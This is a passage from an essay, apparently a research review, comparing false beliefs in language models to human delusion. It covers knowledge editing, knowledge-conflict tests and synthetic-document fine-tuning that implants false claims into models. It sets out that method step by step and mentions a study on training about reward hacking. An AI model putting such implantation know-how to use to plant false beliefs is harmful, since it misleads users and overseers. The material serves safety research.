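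Suppose that two models both answer that Nicolás Maduro governs Venezuela. Model A holds the claim at 99 to 1 and makes full use of evidence. Model B holds it at only 9 to 1, but its *a* is 0.2. Each then reads a news report that is 20 times as probable if US forces have captured Maduro as if they haven't. Model A's odds fall to 99/20, or 4.95 to 1. For model B, 20 to the power 0.2 is about 1.82, so its odds fall to 9/1.82, or 4.94 to 1. Both are now about 83 per cent confident in the false claim, and nobody could tell them apart from their answers at this point. More independent reports of the same strength separate them quickly:

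| Reports read | Model A's confidence in the false claim | Model B's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 20% | 73% |
| 3 | 1% | 60% |

Model B starts with a weaker false belief than model A but ends with a stronger one. It needs four reports before it favours the truth, while model A needs two.

Each model's odds follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, starting at the prior odds with a slope that depends on *a*. One point can't determine a line, so researchers have to measure a model's confidence at two or more levels of evidence. Several levels are better, because 99 per cent and 90 per cent confidence are hard to tell apart in a model's answers.

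Estimating *a* also requires knowing how strong the evidence is. Suppose a third model assigns the website low reliability and treats the report as only 1.82 times as probable if the capture happened as if it did not. If this model starts at 9 to 1 and applies that ratio in full, it will give the same answer as model B. That would be reasonable if the website is unreliable. A researcher can test this explanation by showing the model reports from the same website on subjects where it has no stored claim. If the model readily accepts those reports, low assigned reliability does not explain its answer. The reports must also be independent, since three newspapers that reprint one agency story provide little more evidence than one.

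A confident reasoner should find contrary evidence surprising, but can easily mistake this surprise for a reason to reject the evidence. *Abductive inference and delusional belief* (Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton, 2009), which introduced the Bayesian version of the two-factor account, gives the example of a man who is 99 per cent sure that the woman in his house is a stranger. The probability that his friends and family will say she is his wife is 0.9 if she is and 0.01 if she is not. Before he hears from them, he should therefore give this testimony a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.9, or just under 2 per cent.

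Once he has heard it, though, he should update on the ratio of 90, which lowers his odds from 99:1 to about 1:1. A second independent piece of evidence as strong as the first would leave him about 1 per cent sure. A model makes a similar mistake when it calls a good report fake because the event is so improbable. The prior odds already include that improbability, so the model counts it twice.

### Two opposite second factors

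An *a* below 1 corresponds to Coltheart's version of the second factor, in which the patient keeps an existing belief. McKay describes nearly the opposite fault, a readiness to accept whatever explains the latest data. A model with this fault, called over-acceptance, would give too little weight to its prior odds and abandon true claims when a user asserted something false. The two faults need opposite corrections, so "second factor" here always means a failure to use contrary evidence.

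McKay's formula puts both faults on a single scale. If models work the same way, training a model to take documents more seriously could push it into over-acceptance. But this trade-off isn't mathematically necessary, because a model could in principle make full use of strong evidence and still give a stranger's bare assertion very little weight.

McKay objects that a person unable to revise beliefs could never have formed the delusion. This objection is much weaker for language models, because a model learns claims during training and reads the evidence later, in its context. A fault in using the context therefore can't have stopped it from learning the false claim.

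Coltheart and colleagues had made a similar distinction in people between data that arise inside the patient, which the patient reasons about well, and outside testimony, which the patient rejects. It is hard to see why a brain would be divided this way, but a language model's weights and context are separate.

### Three predictions

If the two factors are separate in models, researchers should be able to find two models that give the same false answer with the same confidence when they have no documents, but only one of which gives it up when shown evidence. Two-factor theorists tried to make the same comparison between Capgras patients and patients with frontal damage. It should be easier with models, because a researcher can train the same false claim into each of them and check that it is equally strong. If all models with the same prior odds changed their answers after the same amount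 of evidence, a second factor would be unnecessary.

The fault in evaluation should also appear across unrelated claims. A model that gives evidence about Venezuela one-fifth of its proper weight should give roughly the same fraction to evidence about a football result or the head of a company, after allowing for different prior odds. Patients with delusions don't seem to be rigid across unrelated beliefs, and McKay suggested that Coltheart could avoid this problem by confining the fault to one kind of mental processing.

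One could make a similar retreat for models by saying that *a* is low for one claim and normal for the rest, but that would change the theory. The resistance would then be specific to that claim, and better described as the weight of the belief, meaning how much new evidence it takes to change it. In a single conversation, ChatGPT denied both Maduro's capture and Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor. This fits the prediction of a general fault but supports it only weakly, since both claims concern recent political news.

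The third prediction is that repairing one fault should leave the other unchanged. If developers replace a false stored claim with a true one, the model's use of evidence about other claims should stay the same. If they instead train the model to use evidence better, its answers without documents should stay the same, including the wrong ones. Both results together would be a double dissociation, and a more convincing one than neuropsychologists can get from naturally occurring brain damage. A repair that changed both measures would be harder to interpret, because the two faults might share a cause or the training might only have had side effects.

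### Delusion as a confident error

Writers on AI have long borrowed psychiatric terms, especially "hallucination", the usual word for a plausible but false output. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued for choosing these metaphors more carefully, because a precise one can help people understand how models fail. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for a wrong answer that persists despite any change made when the model is run, such as a reworded prompt or a different random seed. It contrasts this with "semantic illusion", in which the model has stored the right information but still answers wrongly. Rewording a question adds no evidence about the answer, so a confabulation in this sense could come from the first factor alone.

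Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, come closer to the psychiatric idea. They define a delusion as a hallucination in which the model has unusually high belief. Their threshold is the model's average confidence in its correct answers. They classify wrong answers above this threshold as delusions and other wrong answers as ordinary hallucinations.

They tested open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on two sets of general-knowledge questions, and estimated belief in five ways. The first used the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, and the second used how often it gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. The third asked the model whether its answer was true and measured the probability it gave to the word "True". The last two asked the model for a percentage, either along with its answer or afterwards.

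The share of errors counted as delusions depended greatly on how confidence was measured. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, got 28.8 per cent of the questions wrong in TriviaQA, one of the two sets. Repeated asking classed 20.1 per cent of those errors as delusions, while using the percentage the model stated after answering classed 69.1 per cent of the same errors that way. Averaging three of the measures gave 16.7 per cent. Larger models made fewer errors, but a similar share of those errors were confident. Measured by word probabilities, delusions fell from 8.3 per cent of all answers in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to 5.8 per cent in one with 72 billion, but rose slightly as a share of errors, from 20.8 to 23.4 per cent.

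Xu and colleagues then looked for signs that the delusions were harder to remove. They instructed models to answer "I don't know" when unsure. Under the prompt that produced the most refusals, Llama declined 40.3 per cent of the questions that had produced delusions and 69.7 per cent of those that had produced ordinary hallucinations.

Further training gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama on 10,000 questions, using "I don't know" as the answer to those it had got wrong. When these made up half of the training set, Llama declined to answer 72.7 per cent of the questions that had produced delusions and 91.3 per cent of the others, but it also declined more than half of all questions. The researchers also showed models their earlier answers and told them to reply "I insist" only if they still thought the answer completely accurate. The models insisted more often on delusions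 than on ordinary hallucinations.

Xu and colleagues describe delusions as persisting despite counterevidence, but none of these three tests supplied any evidence about the individual answers. The model is about as likely to be asked to think again when its answer is right as when it is wrong, so the request has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Since 1 to any power is 1, the formula predicts no change whatever the value of *a*. The reflection test therefore mainly measures the model's existing confidence, which the researchers had already used to pick out the delusions.

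High confidence in a false answer doesn't by itself show a second factor. A model with perfectly calibrated confidence will still make some confident errors, even if nothing is wrong with how it evaluates evidence. If such a model gives 1,000 answers at 95 per cent confidence, about 50 will be wrong. If its average confidence in correct answers is 90 per cent, all 50 will count as delusions under this definition.

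One of the remedies in the same paper is a better test. Xu and colleagues gave three models 20 retrieved passages with each TriviaQA question, and the errors changed as follows:

| Model | Delusions, as a share of all answers | Ordinary hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% → 2.6% | 21.5% → 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% → 2.7% | 31.6% → 9.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.6% → 4.1% | 31.5% → 14.2% |

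When Llama had something to read, its delusions fell by 65 per cent and its ordinary hallucinations by 68 per cent. The two drops were almost equal for Qwen, and for Mistral delusions fell further than ordinary hallucinations. If these confident errors had involved a special resistance to evidence, they should have fallen less than the ordinary ones. Most of them look like strong cases of the first factor, since they went away when the model had something to read.

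The comparison is limited because the totals don't show whether the remaining delusions were the original ones, and some passages may not have contained the answer. The prompt also told the models to answer from the documents unless these were unhelpful. A few of the remaining errors could involve a second factor, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

The paper's other remedy was voting, which discarded an answer unless other models agreed with it. When all three other models had to agree, Llama's delusions fell to 1.2 per cent, but its correct answers fell from 69.3 to 31.1 per cent. Voting keeps errors from users without changing the model's beliefs.

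The causes that Xu and colleagues identify also belong to the first factor. They trained models on questions about fictional entities and added wrong answers to the data. Delusions rose faster when the wrong answers were consistent than when they varied. Some delusions appeared even when every answer in the training data was correct, apparently because the model confused similar questions. Removing the training questions that resembled those that produced delusions reduced delusions from 0.7 to 0.1 per cent of answers.

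### When a model's own words count as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use "delusion" for a different fault, in which a model treats its own output as evidence about the world. In their simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the box containing it. In these records, whenever the expert opens box 1, the prize is there.

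Now the model picks box 1 at random, with no information about where the prize is. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it will predict with certainty that the prize is in box 1. The correct probability is still one half, because a random choice carries no information about the boxes. Treating the model's own actions as interventions, a term from the mathematics of causation, corrects this error. The model can then learn from the results of an action, but not from the fact that it chose the action.

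Ortega and colleagues also simulated a model choosing repeatedly among five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. In one run, a model that treated its own choices as evidence picked the same poor machine 19 times out of 20, although it won only five times. Models that treated their choices as interventions tried more machines and mostly settled on the best one.

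The same thing could happen in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, agrees when the customer corrects it to tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers the next time the customer asks. A language model reads its own earlier replies as part of the context, and if it treats them the same as outside information, each reply makes similar replies more likely.

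A model can persist in a false belief this way without a low *a*. Model A, from the example above, makes full use of every news report, but suppose it also counts each of its own denials as equally strong evidence against the event. One report lowers the odds against the event from 99 to 1 down to 4.95 to 1, and one more denial restores them to 99 to 1. If the model issued a denial after every report, a user could keep pasting in reports with no lasting effect. The chatbot that called the BBC's report of Maduro's capture fabricated had already denied the capture earlier in the conversation, so that denial may have contributed to its resistance.

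Researchers can remove this influence by presenting each amount of evidence in a new conversation. If the resistance disappears, the model's own replies were probably the cause. It isn't clear how common the problem is in current chatbots. The fast-food conversation is invented, and Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the outside information is clear.

### Does the analogy hold?

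The most serious objection is that a language model has no separate part for evaluating beliefs, though some other AI systems do. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies programs that plan by generating possible future situations and trying to reach them. In one of the test games, the player has to collect a sword and a shield, and can't drop either. A program that already has the sword may still generate a situation in which it doesn't, and make a plan that depends on reaching it. The paper calls this delusional behaviour.

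To fix this, they added an evaluator, a second component that estimates how many steps it would take to reach each imagined situation and rejects the impossible ones. They took the idea from the human brain's belief evaluation system, which *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likens to a firewall. The evaluator reduced delusional behaviour without any change to the component that generated the impossible situations. Developers can therefore repair one fault in these programs without touching the other, because the two functions are separate components.

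In a language model, the same weights produce the stored claim and process the evidence against it. This doesn't settle whether the model has one fault or two, since one network can perform two functions that vary independently. The formula alone can't establish two faults either, because any steady response to evidence has a starting point and a slope, and a single process could determine both. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, apply a theory in which a disorder is a network of symptoms that can sustain one another. They report finding such structures in language models, with denser connections in larger ones. If a false claim and the resistance to correcting it were linked in this way, repairing either would change the other.

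Separate components may not stay independent either. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* models delusion with two artificial networks, one that produces simulated experiences and one that classifies experiences as real or simulated. A fault in the first network produces the strange idea, and a fault in the second causes it to be accepted as real. This is probably the closest anyone has come to building the two-factor account into a neural network, although the paper's theory is about the brain. The second network also helps train the first. If the second were faulty, it would classify simulated experiences as real, and the first would gradually get worse.

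Something similar could happen to language models if developers train new models on text that older models wrote. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on its own output would reinforce its existing biases. A model that failed to correct an error could pass it on as a stored claim.

The first factor in a delusion can be unconscious, which weakens the objection that delusions begin with an abnormal experience and nobody knows whether language models have experiences. Coltheart and colleagues chose the term abnormal "data" because people are not aware of their autonomic nervous systems. On their account, a man with Capgras delusion doesn't notice that his autonomic response to his wife's face is missing. He is first aware of the belief that this woman is not his wife. A false claim from a language model's weights can likewise serve as abnormal data without the model experiencing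 anything.

The word "abnormal" fits less well, because an outdated claim is a normal result of normal training. Claims that a model learned from false text are a little closer to Capgras delusion, because the training data were wrong from the start.

The lack of a healthy baseline may be a bigger problem in practice. Neuropsychologists can compare a patient with ordinary people of the same age, but there is no ordinary language model to use as the standard. Setting *a* = 1 as the ideal doesn't provide a baseline, because healthy people probably don't meet that ideal either. Coltheart and colleagues liken the patient's rejection of evidence to a much exaggerated version of the way scientists cling to a favourite theory.

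Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using each model as its own control. They can compare how it uses evidence about claims it has stored with how it uses evidence about invented subjects, or measure it before and after a repair. Such comparisons would be enough to test the three predictions. Deciding how much resistance counts as a fault is harder, because it depends on what the model is for. The developer of a chatbot for anonymous users may want it to give much less than full weight to text those users paste in.

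## How false and outdated claims are stored, and what overwriting them does

A language model stores claims in its weights, not in a list that someone could look through and correct. During pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, the weights are adjusted to make the words in each batch of text slightly more probable. If many texts repeat a claim, many of these adjustments push in the same direction, and the model eventually learns the claim.

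Older claims have an advantage under this procedure. If the training text contained 9,900 passages that call Eric Adams the mayor of New York and 100 that call Zohran Mamdani the mayor, a model that only matched these frequencies would give the outdated claim odds of 99 to 1. Real passages often include a date or another clue to when they were written, which a good predictor uses, but a user's question usually has no such clue.

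The imbalance is worst for events just before the knowledge cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years, in retrospectives, encyclopaedia entries and passing mentions, so a developer who collects text in June will find much less about an event in May than about a similar one three years earlier. Articles containing the old version of a claim also remain in the training text, so the model learns to predict both versions. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that when claims conflict, which claim a model adopts depends partly on how often each appears.

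An outdated claim also needs a different repair from one that was never true. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) draws on a distinction in formal theories of belief between revision, when we learn more about an unchanged world, and update, when the world has changed. New York's change of mayor calls for an update. The model's answers about 2024 should still name Adams as mayor, so replacing his name with his successor's everywhere would introduce errors about the past.

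### The current year as a test case

Every model's estimate of the current year goes out of date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) measures this estimate in two ways. The indirect way uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model gives most of the probability to "was" or "were". As the year in the prompt rises, "is", "are" and "will" become more probable, and the first year in which they overtake the past forms is the current year implied by the model's grammar. The direct way is to ask the model for the year, using ten prompts such as a request for a story that opens with the current year.

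The researchers tried the tense test on 13 models fresh from pre-training. The implied year was off from the end of the training data by about ten months on average. An older method, which looks for the date of the texts that a model predicts best, was off by 2.7 years, and its estimates were always too early. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose data ran to December 2023, it gave May 2019. Such early estimates would be expected if older text dominates the training data. The researchers also found that in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the year that most often followed the word "In" was 2008 in the first stage of pre-training and 2010 in the second, although the data ran to 2023.

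OLMo 2 did badly at this point when asked directly what year it was. Its answers averaged between 2011 and 2016, depending on the model's size and the stage of training, with only about 5 per cent confidence. The next phase of training uses example conversations to turn a text predictor into an assistant. After that phase, all ten prompts produced the answer 2023. To find out why, the team repeated the phase with altered conversations. When they removed every example that contained a year, the answer settled on 2021. When they shifted all the years by a fixed number, the answer shifted by the same number. So the model had learned its stated year mostly from the conversations, but the year implied by its grammar came from pre-training.

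Choosing a verb tense and answering the direct question also seem to work differently inside the network. For verb tense, the team found a single direction in the network's internal activity, at the point where the model reads the year. Replacing the value along that direction with the value from a different year changed the tense to match. They found no comparably stable mechanism for the direct question, because the parts of the network that mattered varied with the wording.

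They then tried to move a small OLMo 2 model to eight target years. Two of the targets show the pattern:

| Method | Target 1988: stated year | Target 1988: year implied by tense | Target 2041: stated year | Target 2041: year implied by tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target year in the developer's instructions | 1988 | 2022 | 2041 | 2024 |
| Further training on shifted years | 1988 | 2020 | 2041 | 2040 |
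| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 | 2020 |
| Weight edit aimed at verb tense | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 |

When instructions gave the model the year, across 351 target years, it stated exactly that year in 94.6 per cent of cases but implied it in only 1.7 per cent. Larger and newer models also showed a gap between the stated and implied years, though it was sometimes smaller. The best of them, a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights, stated the target year every time and implied it 53.3 per cent of the time.

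Further training on shifted years moved both years to within a year of the target when the target was 2029 or 2041, and failed mainly for distant targets such as 1988 and 2223. The paper's conclusion that no method moves both years at once is therefore a little too pessimistic, since a developer updating a model normally needs to shift them by only a year or two.

A belief, as defined earlier, is something a model relies on across differently worded tasks. A model that says it is 2041 and then writes about 2030 in the future tense does not rely on its own answer, even if the verb after "In 2030 there" reflects a habit of phrasing more than a claim about the date. One sentence in the context changed the stated year but barely changed the verb tense. The prior odds behind the verb tense may be much higher, or the model may use less of the evidence when choosing the verb. The experiment supplied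 only one level of evidence, so it can't separate these explanations.

### Editing one claim in the weights

The most direct way to repair the first factor is to find the stored claim and change it. Steering vectors, by contrast, alter a network's activity while it runs but leave the stored claim in place. The best-known editing methods are ROME, from 2022, and its successor MEMIT. As *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains, ROME treats part of one layer of the network as a memory that pairs keys with values. The key, *k*, is a list of numbers that represents the subject of a sentence, such as New York. Multiplying it by the layer's weights, *W*, gives the value, *v*, another list of numbers, which makes a particular answer more probable.

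An edit takes three steps:

1. Run the model on sentences about the subject and record the key *k*.
2. Search for a new value, *v*_new, that makes the model give the new answer.
3. Change *W* just enough that *k* now produces *v*_new.

In its simplest form, the third step is:

*W*_new = *W* + (*v*_new − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W*_new by *k* gives exactly *v*_new. For any other key *q*, the output changes by (*v*_new − *Wk*) × (*k*ᵀ*q*)/(*k*ᵀ*k*). The change is zero only if *q* is at right angles to *k*, so claims with similar keys can change when they shouldn't. ROME's actual formula also accounts for how common different keys are, to protect other claims.

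Claims with very different keys have the opposite problem, because they stay the same even when they depend on the edited claim. For example, an editor might change the answer to "Who is the mayor of New York?" by changing what the key for New York retrieves. But the question "What office does Zohran Mamdani hold?" uses the key for Mamdani, and the edit hardly changes what that key retrieves.

Researchers confirmed this weakness in 2023 and 2024 with two sets of test questions, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, the second by Roi Cohen and colleagues. According to *BlindToChange* (2026), edited models recalled the new fact in these tests but did not update the facts that should have followed from it. Later methods mostly addressed other problems. MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions at right angles to a sample of knowledge it is meant to preserve,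 which reduces damage to other claims but does not update the claims that follow from the edited one.

Some newer work does address the consequences of overwriting a fact. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) trains a model on its own outputs instead of rewriting a single association, and checks for "epistemic dissonance", in which the model's output states the new claim, then contradicts it and never returns to it. *ViAdminShift* (2026) points out that even tests built from real changes usually insert each change separately, whereas real events change many facts at once. It uses Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform to test whether a model with information about the reform also applies it to individual wards.

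An edit can also change the answer a model writes without changing the one it picks in a multiple-choice question. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, used three recent editing methods to correct 1,000 answers in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They checked whether the model wrote the new answer when asked, then gave it a multiple-choice question that included both the old and the new answer.

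| | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer | Chooses it after reading a passage for the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit greatly changed the model's written answers but hardly changed its choices. AlphaEdit changed both, but its success vanished when the prompt included a single passage supporting the old answer. These passages were unusually persuasive, because the unedited model had generated them and the researchers kept only those that led it back to its original answer. Still, a chatbot that searches the web will retrieve many old articles, and an edit this fragile would not stop them from bringing back the old answer.

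Repairs worked less well when repeated. Gu and colleagues corrected the same claims, edited them to false answers, and then corrected them again. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the correct answer 79.4 per cent of the time after the first correction and 56.8 per cent after the second. A developer who relied on editing to keep a model current would have to repeatedly rewrite some claims, such as who holds an office.

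### What editing does to other evidence

If the two factors are separate, correcting some stored claims should not affect how a model uses evidence about others. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Anand made 1,000 edits to a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, either one after another or in batches, and tested it on 174 facts about subjects that none of the edits had mentioned.

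For each fact, the model read a passage and Anand compared the probabilities of two answers:

*M* = log P(answer in the conflicting passage) − log P(remembered answer)

This is the negative logarithm of the posterior odds in the earlier formula. One passage agreed with the remembered answer. The other three gave the same rival answer, one as a genuine update, one as a plain false claim, and one as a false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority. A model that judges evidence well should have a high *M* for some passages and a low *M* for others.

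After 1,000 edits by a cautious form of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), the model still scored 62.75 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. But the spread of *M* across the 174 facts had fallen by 36 per cent for the plain false claims. With MEMIT, the spread fell by 38 per cent and the MMLU score fell to 60.5 per cent. The model's margins also became a worse guide to when it was right. In the quarter of decisions with the largest margins, the error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 per cent.

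Anand then gave the models a correct, an outdated and a misleading document in the same context and had them answer questions. The unedited model answered 59.2 per cent correctly, the fine-tuned model 47.1 per cent, and the model edited with MEMIT 45.4 per cent.

Random weight changes of the same size as the cautious edits had almost no effect, so disturbing the weights doesn't by itself explain the effect of those edits. Larger random changes reproduced most of MEMIT's shift towards trusting passages, but they reduced the spread much less.

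This is a problem for anyone who wants to repair the first factor and leave the second alone, but it doesn't show that the two have a common cause. Fine-tuning moved the model towards its remembered answers, which resembles the second factor, while MEMIT moved it slightly towards the passages, which resembles over-acceptance. If one fault caused both the stored claim and the resistance to evidence, different ways of editing the same claims would probably have changed the resistance in the same direction. The shifts seem better explained as side effects of the editing methods.

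The number of edits also matters. A thousand is a lot, and some published settings ruined the model altogether. After editing with AlphaEdit, this Qwen model did no better than guessing on the exam, although the standard checks on its edits still showed no problem. On a second model, Mistral 7B, the harm from cautious fine-tuning varied more than threefold when only the order of the edits changed. The experiment also defines good evidence by how a passage presents its claim, which is only part of what a careful reader would consider.

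### Further training, and synthetic documents

Developers can also change a claim by training the model further on text that contains the new version, without having to find the claim in the weights. The simplest approach is to repeat the claim in many different wordings. Slocum and colleagues compared this with training on varied documents, using 40,000 texts in both cases. Rewordings of a single description worked about as well for direct questions. They did much worse when a task or a chain of reasoning depended on the claim, and results on these tests improved as the documents became more varied. Varied documents partly address the weakness that Cohen's test exposed, because they connect a claim to many other subjects, while a single edit changes one association.

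The varied documents came from a method known as synthetic document fine-tuning, which Slocum and colleagues adapted from earlier work at Anthropic. Researchers use it mainly to implant false claims, since a model with a known false belief is useful for testing safety methods. It has five steps:

1. Write several paragraphs that describe a world in which the claim is true, with background, reasons and consequences.
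2. Have a language model list kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news reports, textbooks and academic papers, and write thousands of them.
3. Have it criticise and revise each document.
4. Put the same tag at the start of each one, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Train the model on the mixture in the same way as in pre-training.

Without the fourth step, the model brings up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations, for example by mentioning a particular drug for motor neurone disease when someone asks about careers in health policy. The training doesn't teach the model to produce the tag, so the model learns the documents' content but is less inclined to mention it where it isn't relevant.

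A full set of documents costs about $80 per claim. Belief usually appeared with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and consistency between documents mattered more than realism.

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and sometimes they also listed the specific errors. The notices weakened belief only in the most absurd claims. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the model easily recognised that they were false, yet training on them still implanted the claims. Unlike a patient with the second factor, the model could evaluate the documents, but training put the claims into the weights without using that ability.

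### How deeply do models believe implanted claims?

Slocum and colleagues used 24 false claims to compare three methods in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. The first method put the claim in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, using the most effective of 20 prompts written by Claude. The second was AlphaEdit, and the third was synthetic documents. The claims fell into four groups by plausibility:

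- false events after the knowledge cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- false events before the cutoff, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square

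Three tests measured whether the model used a claim without being reminded of it. For the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and roughly estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models given the claim in their instructions and models trained on synthetic documents both used it widely, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it changes single associations, so the researchers had to cut each story into many short statements.

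The methods' results differed more clearly when the researchers challenged the models. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also showed it text based on the false claim and asked what was wrong with the text, and they had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Models with the claim in their instructions often dropped it, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and some tried to persuade Claude that it was true.

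Letting a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering made little difference, even when the prompt included an instruction to look for contradictions. The model switched positions partway through its reasoning 10 per cent of the time or less. For the cake claim, it described 350°F as common advice and then settled on 450°F. Among open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, the larger ones believed implanted claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones.

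The third set of measurements used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the network's internal activity. Ordinary probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But they gave similar results for the claims in the system prompt, which the model had abandoned when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief.

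The team therefore built a stricter probe for a smaller Llama model. They implanted 20 true claims as well as 20 false ones, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising which claims had come from synthetic documents. This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

Egregious claims stayed brittle throughout. The model trained on false physics used the inverse-cube law to solve problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. Training was generally more successful for claims that the original model rated as more plausible. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question explained nearly 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most measures.

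A model that holds a claim in conversation may also not be guided by it in later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to keep the model from becoming badly behaved in other ways when it later learned to reward hack, but they did not.

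### Does defending a false claim require a second fault?

Implanting a false claim is meant to imitate only the first factor. Yet the models trained on documents defended the implanted claims against argument, which looks like the second factor. The training may also have changed how they evaluate evidence, or they may have evaluated it normally but relied on stored knowledge that the training had changed.

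The second reading is more plausible than it may seem, because thousands of documents implant much more than one sentence. One of the 24 claims was that Kansas voters had narrowly passed an amendment removing abortion rights protections in August 2022, when in fact they rejected it. The documents gave a margin of 52 to 48 per cent and explained it by a surge of rural voters. When the opposing model objected, the trained model answered with those details. Someone who had grown up reading forged newspapers might do the same, even if their reasoning were sound.

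The objections were also weak evidence. In the published exchange, the opponent argues that such a thin majority was unlikely to have changed the law so quickly, but never mentions that the amendment lost. This objection could be raised about as easily if the claimed result were real as if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a model that makes full use of evidence should barely change its belief.

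Slocum and colleagues also tried much stronger evidence. They wrote the beginning of a reply in which the model appeared to search the web and find a detailed account of the truth, and belief in the implanted claims fell sharply. They then gave models that hadn't been trained on the false claims a search result supporting them. For most kinds of claim, these models accepted the falsehood about as often as the trained models had accepted the truth. The trained models seem to have been roughly as open to documents as the other models, which is good evidence against a general fault in evaluation. It isn't conclusive, because the true and false claims may not have been equally strong to begin with.

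The brittle claims support the same conclusion. The model was trained on documents about the inverse-cube law in the same way as on documents about Kansas, but it could still recognise the law as false when asked to criticise it. If the training had damaged evaluation in general, the model should have failed to recognise either claim as false. A better explanation is that it still had a lot of correct physics to check the law against, but very little information that contradicted a slightly different result in Kansas.

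There is also some evidence for the first reading. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 versions of a small Qwen model, each on documents about a different false claim, to compare with a model trained to accept any claim in its prompt. They counted how many of the ten words that the middle layers were closest to producing meant something like "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.534 such words while reading false claims and 0.007 while reading true ones. The trained versions averaged 0.006 for their own claim and 0.324 for claims implanted in the other versions. They could still detect other falsehoods, but the signal was about 40 per cent weaker than in the original model.

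The trained versions were also worse at recognising made-up things. The original model gave made-up things, such as the mineral "orrenite", a 0.8 per cent probability of being real. After training, the average was 34.3 per cent, although confidence in real things hardly changed.

This suggests that training changed more than the implanted claim, but the change is in the wrong direction to explain stubbornness. A model that accepts inventions more readily is closer to over-acceptance, so it should be easier to talk out of a claim. The change may not involve evaluation at all. After training on 10,000 documents full of invented names, the model may have learned only that unfamiliar names often refer to real things.

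Researchers could separate the two readings by measuring a model's confidence at several levels of evidence, before and after implanting a single false claim. If the training changed how the model evaluates evidence, the model would also respond less to reports against unrelated claims, but if it changed only stored knowledge, those responses would stay the same. The experiment could combine Slocum and colleagues' method of implanting one claim at a time with the approach of Anand, who tested responses to evidence on unrelated facts but changed 1,000 claims at once.

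Researchers could also test whether supporting details make an implanted claim more resistant to argument. They would train two models on the same claim, one with explanations and one without, adjusting the training so that both were equally confident in it. If only the model trained with explanations kept asserting the claim when given counterarguments, the resistance would come from what it had learned about the subject. Correcting the claim and its supporting details should then remove the resistance, without a separate repair to how the model evaluates evidence.

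## Which claims yield to the context and which do not

Researchers who implant a claim know exactly what they taught the model, but most of a model's beliefs come from ordinary training. To measure how firmly a model holds these beliefs, researchers usually run a knowledge-conflict experiment. They record what the model answers from its weights alone, show it a passage that contradicts the answer, and count how often the answer changes.

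### The standard experiment

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, set out a simple version of the design. One of their questions asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and it goes through four steps:

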